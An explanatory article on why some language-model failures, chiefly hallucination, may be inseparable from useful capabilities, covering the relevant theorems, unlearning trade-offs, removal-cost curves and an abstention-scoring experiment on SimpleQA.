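# Model flaws inseparable from the capabilities that make models useful

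## What does it mean for a flaw to be inseparable from a capability?

Large language models, the programs that write the replies in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have faults like other software, and developers correct many of them without harming the rest of the product. But some failures seem to come from what makes a model useful, which is its ability to write sentences that appear nowhere in its training data, apply a good deal of science and software engineering, and explain things well. Someone who calls such a failure inseparable from a capability claims that nobody can remove the failure without losing some of the capability. This claim has several meanings, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

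Hallucination, in which a model confidently states a plausible falsehood, is the simplest case. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Each answer had the right format and nothing marked it as a guess, so a reader could not have told it from a correct one.

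The second case comes from computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model searches a program's source code for vulnerabilities, which are mistakes an attacker could use. When it finds one, it writes a report with steps to reproduce the problem and a working demonstration of the attack. The program's maintainers want this report so they can repair the mistake, but an intruder would want it too.

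Persuasion is harder to see as a failure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a British policy stance from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade by supplying information. Some people who initially opposed a stance supported it afterward. The experiment measured stated opinions, not votes, on the sort of question that voters face. A voter who changes sides after reading a clear and accurate account of a policy has gained something, but a campaign could use the same skill at explanation to make a selective or false case.

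### What training puts into a model

A trained model consists of a program that does arithmetic and a long list of numbers called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections between simple processing units, which are arranged in layers and together form a neural network. DeepSeek-V3 has about 600 billion weights. The program turns the user's text into numbers, passes them through the layers, and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and starts again.

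Nobody writes the weights by hand. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and have it predict each next word from the words before it. A training algorithm scores every prediction with a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log p(the word that actually came next)

Here p is the probability the model gave to that word, and log is the natural logarithm. The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right word a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. The algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no label in this process marks a statement as true or false. The model receives samples of fluent language and learns to approximate their distribution.

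Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant, so developers adjust it in post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual techniques. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, reward outputs that human raters prefer, or reward correct answers where a computer can check them, as in mathematics and programming. All of these techniques change the same weights that pretraining set. Developers can also use post-training to encourage the model to abstain, for example by writing "I don't know". A question with one right answer can therefore lead to a correct answer, an error or an abstention, and developers can reduce errors by increasing either correct answers or abstentions.

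Because language models are built this way, an engineer cannot repair a hallucination like an ordinary bug. If a calendar program prints "30 February", a programmer can find the rule about the lengths of months in its code and correct it. A language model's code contains no rule about birthdays, viruses or housing policy. It runs the same multiplications and additions whatever the subject, and only the input and how the weights act on it change from one answer to the next. Any one weight may contribute to answers on many topics. But some behaviours may depend on a small group of weights, and researchers have to run experiments to find out which behaviours do.

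### Three senses of the word

A failure is inseparable *in use* when the same output helps one person and enables another to do harm. The vulnerability report is one example. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) gives another from biology, where the virology that vaccine developers need can also help someone make a pathogen. The test is whether the same text becomes harmful or harmless depending on the reader's purpose. If it does, the text contains no faulty part for an engineer to remove. An invented birthday fails the test because it is useless to anyone who wanted the real date.

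*In learning*, the failure follows from what training rewards and from the finite data. Pretraining rewards probable continuations. Where language follows a rule, as in spelling, the correct continuation becomes the probable one given enough examples. But birthdays follow no rule, so a model can learn that a date belongs after "was born on" without having any basis for the particular date. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for facts of this sort. They also observe that a model could avoid errors by always outputting "I don't know", or by only reciting passages from a training set with no mistakes, but neither model would be much use as a general assistant. A model that matched the true distribution of language perfectly would also avoid errors, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. The errors therefore come from generalising from limited text, which is also what people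 want the model to do.

That necessity is conditional, but people often omit the condition when they call hallucination inevitable. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute hallucination to training objectives and the incentives that evaluations create, not to an inherent deficiency in language models. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, arguing that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Both statements are consistent with the minimum error rate, which applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Post-training has a different objective and may produce a different result. Anyone who claims that a failure is inseparable in learning should therefore specify the objective and the data.

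The ability to exploit security vulnerabilities may also be inseparable from useful capabilities, though the evidence is weaker. Anthropic did not explicitly train its model to exploit vulnerabilities. According to Carlini and colleagues, the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. This is a developer's account of one model, and it doesn't establish whether different training could have improved patching while limiting the ability to attack.

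In the remaining sense, a failure is inseparable *in the weights*, meaning that it shares parameters with an ability, so removing one damages the other. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses "entanglement" to mean the degree to which two areas of knowledge share structure in a network, whether parameters, internal representations or processing pathways. It distinguishes this from localisation, which is where in the network a piece of knowledge sits. For example, an engineer might find that a model's knowledge of viruses depends on a small, identifiable set of weights, but be unable to delete them safely because they also support its knowledge of ordinary cell biology.

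Critics of removal methods rely on this sense when they argue that knowledge in a large model is so diffuse and interconnected that cutting out the hazardous part must degrade general reasoning. Siddiqui and colleagues, who favour hard limits on what models can do, accept that perfect removal is difficult, but they argue that an imperfect method still has value if it makes hazardous knowledge harder to extract, since most people who might misuse a model have limited resources. This seems right, but it changes the question from whether removal is possible to how much hazardous knowledge can be removed for a given loss of general reasoning.

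A flaw can be inseparable from a capability in one of the three senses but not in another. A model could, hypothetically, store all its knowledge of virology in a detachable block of weights. Deleting the block would leave its poetry and tax advice untouched, so the knowledge would be perfectly separable in the weights. But the deletion would take the same knowledge from a vaccine researcher as from a would-be poisoner, because both were asking for the same thing. Conversely, two subjects may share weights by an accident of training even though no reader ever needs both. Evidence for inseparability in one sense is therefore poor evidence for it in another, and arguments about whether a flaw "can be fixed" often go wrong by switching between senses.

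### Removal cost as a curve

All three senses lead to a question about price: how much usefulness does a developer give up for a given reduction in the failure? Call this the removal cost. Let *r* stand for the share of the failure removed, from 0 to 1. For each available method *m*, let *R(m)* be the share that it removes and *U(m)* the usefulness of the model afterwards, and let *U₀* be the usefulness at the start. The removal cost is then

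C(r) = the minimum of U₀ − U(m), over all methods m with R(m) ≥ r

The curve gives the smallest loss of usefulness that achieves at least the reduction *r*. It never falls as *r* grows, because a method that removes three quarters of a failure also removes at least half of it. Its end point is known, since switching the model off removes every failure and all of the usefulness. A model that always abstains comes close to that point. Because any failure can be removed completely by giving up enough usefulness, failures differ in the shape of the curve before the end point.

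In a hypothetical example, an assistant completes 800 of 1,000 ordinary test tasks, but it sometimes swaps the day and the month when it copies a date, and it sometimes gives hazardous detail in answers about chemistry. Its developer wants to remove both failures. The developer tries several methods at several strengths and records, for each level of reduction in a failure, which option loses the fewest completed tasks.

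| Share of the failure removed | Tasks lost when fixing swapped dates | Tasks lost when removing hazardous chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 40 |
| 50% | 2 | 90 |
| 75% | 3 | 160 |
| 90% | 5 | 260 |

Swapped dates behave like a fixable defect. Their curve is nearly flat, and the assistant loses only 5 tasks out of 800, well under 1%, when 90% of the failure is removed. Any sensible developer would fix the fault. Hazardous chemistry behaves like a failure tied to a capability. Its curve is steep, and the same reduction loses 260 tasks, almost a third of what the assistant could do. The curve also gets steeper as more of the failure is removed, from 1.6 tasks lost per percentage point over the first 25 points to nearly 7 per point between 75% and 90%.

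A single row of such a table can mislead. A developer who stopped at a 25% reduction might report that removing hazardous chemistry lowers the assistant's usefulness by only 5%, and conclude that the problem was manageable. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that separability is a property of the whole trade-off, not of any one setting. On this account, a harmful behaviour is separable if it can be reduced sharply with little loss of usefulness, and entangled if every reduction brings a proportionate loss. Some real failures may fit neither definition. Usefulness may barely change through most of the reduction and then fall sharply, in which case most of the failure is a removable defect, but the rest is hard to remove without making the model much less useful.

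The curve's accuracy also depends on both measurements. Measured usefulness depends on what the developer tests. If the test tasks in the example had included no chemistry, the steep curve would have looked almost flat because the tests would have missed the damage. In their experiments on removing biology from small models, Wybitul and colleagues guard against this by measuring the loss on unrelated subjects and, separately, on neighbouring ones such as medicine and chemistry. The other measurement, the share of the failure removed, can be too high. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. A model that has learned to refuse questions about pathogens may still hold the knowledge, and a persistent user may get it out. Counting refusals as removal would then overstate *r* and make the loss of usefulness look smaller than it is.

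### Why a steep curve may not stay steep

Removal cost is defined relative to the available methods, and the list of methods grows. A new method can lower the curve or leave it unchanged, but it cannot raise it, because developers can still use the old ones. If the measurements are sound, a published curve gives an upper limit on the removal cost, but it cannot rule out a method that achieves the same reduction with a lower removal cost.

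Some of the new methods act during training. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small group of weights for the subject they want to be able to delete. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to that subject, only the reserved weights change. For part of the remaining text, they switch the reserved weights off so that the model learns to manage without them. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. The aim is to keep the subject from becoming entangled with everything else the model learns, since ordinary training doesn't control which weights store which knowledge.

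Wybitul and colleagues used this technique to test whether the curve depends on training. They trained six models on the same text, applied the technique for a different fraction of the training steps in each, and ran the same removal methods on all six. The trade-off differed between models even though the subject matter was the same. The models were tiny by commercial standards, with 254 million weights, and biology articles from Wikipedia stood in for hazardous knowledge, so the experiment cannot establish how much a leading developer would gain. Still, a steep curve measured on one model describes only that model and its training, and another model may have a different curve.

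Inseparability in use is harder to remove. If the same vulnerability report can help a maintainer fix software and an intruder attack it, a model that can no longer write the report loses both the benefit and the harm, however its developers arranged the weights. The developers can still control who receives the report.

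## Why does learning to predict text produce false statements?

Training data contains many falsehoods, and a model that learns from them will repeat some. Removing them would not eliminate errors, because the minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues derived for patternless facts, such as birthdays, holds even if every sentence in the training data is true. Their proof uses the fact that any language model can also serve as a classifier that separates valid statements from invalid ones. If no classifier could separate them, some of the statements the model writes must be invalid.

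### Turning a writer into a classifier

The proof divides a finite set of plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, with |V| and |E| texts respectively. For hallucination, an error is any text with at least one plausible falsehood. Training text follows a probability distribution p, where p(x) is how often the text x appears, and the proof assumes that p gives errors zero probability. The pretrained model has its own distribution q, where q(x) is the probability that it writes x. Its error rate, *err*, is the total probability that q gives to E.

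Now imagine a test in which a classifier has to label single texts "valid" or "error". Half of the items are valid texts, which appear in proportion to p. The other half are errors, each as likely to appear as any other. The model can take this test without further training: it computes q(x) for each item and answers "valid" if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and "error" if not. Call the share of items that it labels wrongly *mis*. Then

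err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is the gap between q(T), how often the model produces a text from a set T, and p(T), how often the training distribution does. The set T contains every text that the model writes with probability greater than 1/|E|.

The inequality follows from counting the classifier's mistakes, which include accepting errors. Each error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the classifier accepts it only if the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|. Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to *err* as to *mis*.

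The classifier can also reject valid texts. Suppose the valid texts it rejects make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test. These texts all lie outside T, so if δ is close to zero, about 30% of the model's output must also fall outside T. Very little of that output can be valid, because the model gives each valid text outside T a probability of at most 1/|E|, and all of them together at most |V|/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors.

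A single birthday illustrates the inequality. Ignoring leap years, a person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. A model whose training data lacks the date, and which treats all 365 dates as equally likely, gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so *mis* is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The inequality gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

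The inequality also holds for a model that always answers "I don't know". If the training text always gives a date, such a model puts all its probability on a response that never occurs in that text. δ is then 1, and the lower bound on the error rate falls below zero. A model with a large δ can therefore avoid the errors.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Pretraining, however, pushes δ toward zero. Suppose the probability a pretrained model gives to every text in T is multiplied by a factor *s*, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. At *s* = 1, the average loss changes with *s* at a rate of q(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. If δ is not zero, some small change in *s* would therefore lower the loss. A model that is flexible enough to make this adjustment, and is trained until no small change lowers the loss, ends up with δ near zero.

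This is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage. The proof requires agreement at only one threshold, and even a model that gives every text the same probability would meet that requirement. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit the argument. The pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so.

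The inequality is true of every language model, including reasoning models and those that search for documents. But it implies that a model makes errors only when δ is small, and only pretraining gives a reason to expect a small δ. If post-training makes a model abstain far more often than people do in the training text, δ rises and the error rate can fall. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a model that doesn't hallucinate to be poorly calibrated, meaning that its output no longer matches the training distribution. Its estimates of whether its own answers are correct could still be accurate.

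### Facts that appear once

The minimum error rate depends on how hard the sorting is. A good classifier makes few mistakes about spelling, so the inequality sets a low minimum for spelling errors. To model arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. The training data consists of N questions, each paired with either the correct answer or an abstention, which counts as valid. Later questions come from the same distribution.

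In this setting a model can memorise each answer that appears in its training data. It has no information about the rest, so its errors depend on the missing mass, which is the chance that a new example contains a fact absent from that data. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If one example is removed at random from the training data, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else equals the share of examples whose fact appears only once. The removed example is much like a new one, so this share, called the singleton rate, is a good estimate of the missing mass.

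The proof then uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers that the data doesn't contain. One may as well imagine that nature picks the missing answers after training has finished. Against answers picked that way, any classifier does no better than a coin toss, so *mis* is at least about half of the missing mass, and doubling it gives back the whole. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

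where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question (the smallest such number, if it varies). If 20% of the birthday facts in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. With a billion examples, the two middle terms take off about half a percentage point each, which leaves 19% when δ is 0. With only a million examples they take off much more, and the guaranteed minimum is under 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes very close to the minimum. It recites the answers it has seen and guesses at random on the others.

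The errors occur on birthdays that never appeared in the training data, and those that appeared exactly once are used only to estimate how many are missing. Country capitals recur so often that their singleton rate is practically zero, so the formula sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

Adding more "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for abstentions in the data. A calibrated model learns to abstain on each question about as often as writers do in the text. But whether a writer admitted not knowing someone's birthday has little to do with whether the date is missing from the model's training data.

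A model's own limitations can cause hallucinations even when its training data contains the relevant facts. People list books and articles in many places, so the singleton rate for references should be low, yet invented references were among the best-known early hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Trigram models, an older type of language model, clearly show this kind of error. They predict each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Models that use more of the sentence don't have this problem.

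Letter counting is a more recent example. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. It receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. Kalai and colleagues report that the company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly. These errors came from particular model designs and went away with better ones. The minimum error rate for arbitrary facts doesn't depend on the design, so among the causes considered here it is the best candidate for a flaw that can't be separated from useful capabilities during learning.

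### Must a model be calibrated to hallucinate?

The link between hallucination and facts that appear once is older than the classification argument. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved it for a simpler world without questions or abstentions, in which each document contains at most one fact and none is false. Their example is a post about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, then about half of the lunches that a calibrated model describes never happened. With a probability of at least 99%,

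hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The term with the factor of 300 is usually tiny, because there are vastly more false lunches than true ones. The proof also needs a regularity assumption: given the training data, no unseen statement is much likelier than the others to be true.

In "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem applies to calibrated models, and they note that developers already use post-training to reduce hallucination, which makes models less calibrated. They also find no statistical reason for a pretrained model to get arithmetic wrong, since it can learn the rules.

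Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to turn the inequality into an equation that would predict the hallucination rate. The coefficients varied too much with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they relied instead on the qualitative relationship between the hallucination rate, the singleton rate and miscalibration. A developer therefore cannot simply calculate the hallucination rate from the singleton rate.

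If calibration leads to hallucination, a model might avoid hallucinating by giving calibration up. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that in Kalai and Vempala's world this is not enough. They say that a model *innovates* if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data. Let U be the set of statements that the data doesn't contain, and K the largest number of facts that the world can hold. If all statements in U are equally likely to be true, a model that innovates has a nonzero hallucination rate with a probability of at least

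1 − K/|U|

At most K of the statements in U are true, and nothing in the data indicates which ones. Each statement in U therefore has a probability of at most K/|U| of being true. With a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, that is at most one in a million, so any statement from U that the model writes is almost certainly false.

More data alone doesn't help. Under these assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's inequality weakens as the training data grows, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava ruled this out by proving a minimum hallucination rate that depends on how much the model innovates, not on the amount of data. In the example with a million facts, there is a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false.

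No working assistant is that bad, which shows how much the result depends on the assumption about unseen statements. A model that has learned arithmetic can correctly write a sum that nobody has written before, because the training data helps it tell true sums from false ones. The theorem also counts a statement as a fact only if it can occur in the source of the training data, whatever the statement means. The result is convincing for statements about lunches and birthdays, but it shouldn't be applied to every new statement a model makes.

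The theorem doesn't require calibration, so it also covers models after post-training, as long as post-training adds no information about which statements are true, though it usually does. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination while the model keeps innovating. Their experiment is a limited test of the theory. They trained simple models, which predict each word from at most six earlier words, on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts that failed rose and fell with the share that were new. But the judges were looking for nonsense, not factual errors, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the pattern extends to modern language models.

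### How much can a model say without error?

Reciting the training data is safe under all these theorems. A separate line of theory is about how much more a learner can produce without making mistakes. It uses a game that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024, in which a "language" is any infinite set of valid strings. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known collection and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the learner must produce a string that the adversary has not yet shown. The learner gets no feedback on whether its string was valid. It succeeds if all its strings are valid from some point on.

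Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed whenever the collection is countable, meaning that its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. However, their learner may cover only a vanishingly small part of the language. Kalai and colleagues cite this work and that of Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas as evidence that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. The second outcome is known as mode collapse.

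The trade-off between breadth and accuracy depends on how breadth is measured. Kleinberg and Wei listed the strings in a fixed order, with preferred ones earlier, and measured breadth as the share of the language that the learner covers as one goes down the list. On this measure, a learner can reach a breadth of one half for every countable collection of languages while making only finitely many errors. No learner can guarantee more, because the adversary may present the other half first. So for countable collections, and with unlimited time, a learner need not choose between accuracy and this kind of breadth.

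A time limit brings back the conflict between avoiding errors and achieving breadth. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) give each string a deadline and count it only if the learner produces it in time. For some collections of languages, every learner that eventually stops making errors has a breadth of zero, however generous the deadlines. Suppose the adversary has shown 2, 4, 8 and 16. The language might contain all whole numbers, or only the powers of two plus the numbers up to some limit. A learner that avoids errors will continue with powers of two, and if the language contains all whole numbers, it will miss the deadlines for almost all of them. A learner that tries 24 may be wrong, but it has a chance of covering the larger language. Ganju and colleagues prove that a learner can again reach a breadth of one half if it may keep making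 errors at a rate that shrinks towards zero, provided that the deadlines grow faster than in proportion to a string's place in the order.

In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) study uncountable collections, whose languages cannot all be put in a numbered list. They let the learner keep making errors forever and measure its hallucination rate, the long-run share of turns on which it is wrong. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection for which a learner can achieve that rate but no lower one. For some collections, an adversary can stop the learner from ever producing a valid string. They also prove that for any hallucination rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, there is a collection for which a learner can achieve both but cannot improve on either, even by accepting a worse value of the other.

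It's unclear how much of this applies to real systems. The languages that computer programs can recognise form a countable collection, because the programs can be numbered, so the limits that Panigrahi and colleagues found apply only to collections that include languages no program can recognise. More importantly, the learner in the game sees valid examples and is never told when it is wrong. This resembles pretraining on clean text, but not a deployed system, whose developers have corrected its errors in post-training and may let it look things up. The learner also has no way to abstain.

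### The argument from computability

The broadest claim of inevitability comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They assume that every input has exactly one correct output and that some computer program could produce all the correct outputs. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, there is at least one input that it gets wrong. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some class, at every stage of training, and list all the possible questions. Then define the truth so that the correct answer to each question differs from the answer of the model with the same number:

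| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Truth | no | yes | no |

Model 1 is wrong about question 1, model 2 about question 2, and so on. If the correct answer to each question n instead differs from the answers of models 1 through n, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The argument also applies to any single model, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world.

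Later papers extended the argument. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) applies it to models that give probabilities, by counting every answer as correct except the one the model considers most probable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) presents the result as a fundamental limit, but notes that the proof needs a truth definable outside the set of models.

That premise is the weak point. The proof defines the truth based on the models' answers, specifically to contradict them. This shows that for every model there is some possible truth on which it fails. It doesn't show whether any model must fail on the actual facts of chemistry or history.

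Xu and colleagues give concrete examples of hard tasks, such as listing all strings of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet. The number of steps this takes doubles with each extra character, so a model whose running time grows more slowly can't complete the list once *n* is large enough. But the model could decline the task instead of giving a false answer.

Abstention also divides the two sides of the dispute over whether hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply to Xu and colleagues with the example of a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and add 3 and 8, and it never states a falsehood because it answers "I don't know" to anything it can't look up or calculate. Under the formal definition in Xu and colleagues' paper, it still hallucinates, because "I don't know" is not the one correct output.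 In their discussion, however, Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and they limit their conclusion to models that eventually answer some question from outside their training data. They also state that their theorem doesn't apply to systems that draw on external knowledge, such as a search engine. The theorem therefore applies beyond pretraining to deployed models, but not to many of the tools that people now use.

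Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. A model may be wrong about infinitely many questions and still almost never give a wrong answer, if people hardly ever ask those questions. Similarly, if someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, there are infinitely many possible counts above 20, but the chance of needing more than 20 tosses is about one in a million.

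Suzuki and colleagues prove that there is a training method that, given enough data, makes the probability of hallucination as small as one likes, whatever the truth is and whatever people tend to ask. The training questions must come from the same distribution as the later ones, and every training answer must be acceptable. Fixing the required amount of data in advance also requires some knowledge of how long the questions are likely to be. This theorem and the pessimistic one, which rests on a diagonal argument, can both hold for the same model. Suzuki and colleagues therefore argue that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the limit shown by the diagonal argument.

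The method in their proof is rote memorisation. It stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns an empty reply to anything else. With enough data, the stored questions include nearly all those that people are likely to ask. But for questions of up to 20 characters from a 27-character alphabet, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They concede that this is an enormous amount and show that, without further assumptions about language, no other method could do much better in the worst case.

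Their result therefore rules out the diagonal argument as an explanation of why chatbots invent birthdays, but it doesn't offer a practical way to stop them. The memoriser fails on exactly the questions that its data doesn't contain, so its failure rate is again a missing mass. It gives no answer to those questions, so it never states a falsehood.

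## What does a model lose when it declines to answer instead of guessing?

A model that declined to answer every question it would otherwise get wrong would never hallucinate, which is why OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable. A model loses almost nothing by declining to guess the arbitrary facts behind the minimum error rate, such as birthdays missing from the training data. If it declined to guess 365 such birthdays, it would give up about one right answer and avoid about 364 wrong ones.

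A model loses more by abstaining when it has partly learned a subject. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a Māori question. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", but a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, it will withhold some correct answers. Users may also find "I don't know" unhelpful, and a cautious model might be less inventive when someone wants a story or a hypothesis.

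### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, so a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero. A guess might be right, so it has a higher expected score than an abstention, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty.

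A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error scores −L. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected score of answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

p > L/(1 + L)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is L = 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with L = 3 and 90% with L = 9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 when L = 1, 0.2 when L = 3, and −1 when L = 9, so the model should abstain only in the last case. Ordinary accuracy scoring sets L = 0, which makes the threshold zero.

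No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, because a wrong capacity limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can adjust how often it abstains. A stated penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't show how likely the model's answer is to be right, so an overconfident model will still guess too often.

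### An experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for reducing hallucination. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. In February 2026, they put these questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, at first without mentioning any scoring rule. They then added a check in which each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the system returned the first one, and otherwise it abstained.

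The table gives the results without the check and then with it. The published scores include accuracy and accuracy minus errors. The other columns are calculated from these two and are correct to within about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
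| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors from three of the models and one third from Claude Opus 4.5, which was already abstaining on a third of the questions. But accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points, so every model would have dropped on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy. With a small penalty for errors, the check would instead raise every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's right answers fell by 10 points and its errors by 19, so its score rises if the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a right answer. For the other three models, an even smaller penalty is enough.

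Next, the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, this alone raised the scores of all four models, and the check raised them further, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. With no penalty, the researchers prompted the models to make their best guess. They also replaced the check with one that picked the better of the two answers, which raised accuracy by a point or two. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

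Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the check, while accuracy scores discourage it. The experiment supports this as a point about scoring, but it did not test whether leaderboards lead developers to build models that guess. An open rubric also does not recover the right answers lost when the check makes a model abstain. The gain in accuracy at zero penalty came from a version of the check that never abstains. Users rarely state a penalty, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so a deployed model usually has to infer how much an error would matter.

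Many errors survived the check because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) found a similar weakness in a filter that checked whether answers were consistent and supported by the supplied text. When two sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o tended to pick one and stick to it, and the filter let through 7 of 10 such answers. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all of them, but it also made GPT-4o withhold one of the 10 answers that the sources supported. The test had only 50 items and used older models.

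### How many withheld answers were right?

In the four-model experiment, between a fifth and a third of the answers the check withheld were right. The share was lower for GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model that abstains often without any check. It got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. When Kalai and colleagues told it that errors carried no penalty, it answered nearly everything, with 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Each extra right answer came with almost ten extra errors, so the model had lost very little by abstaining.

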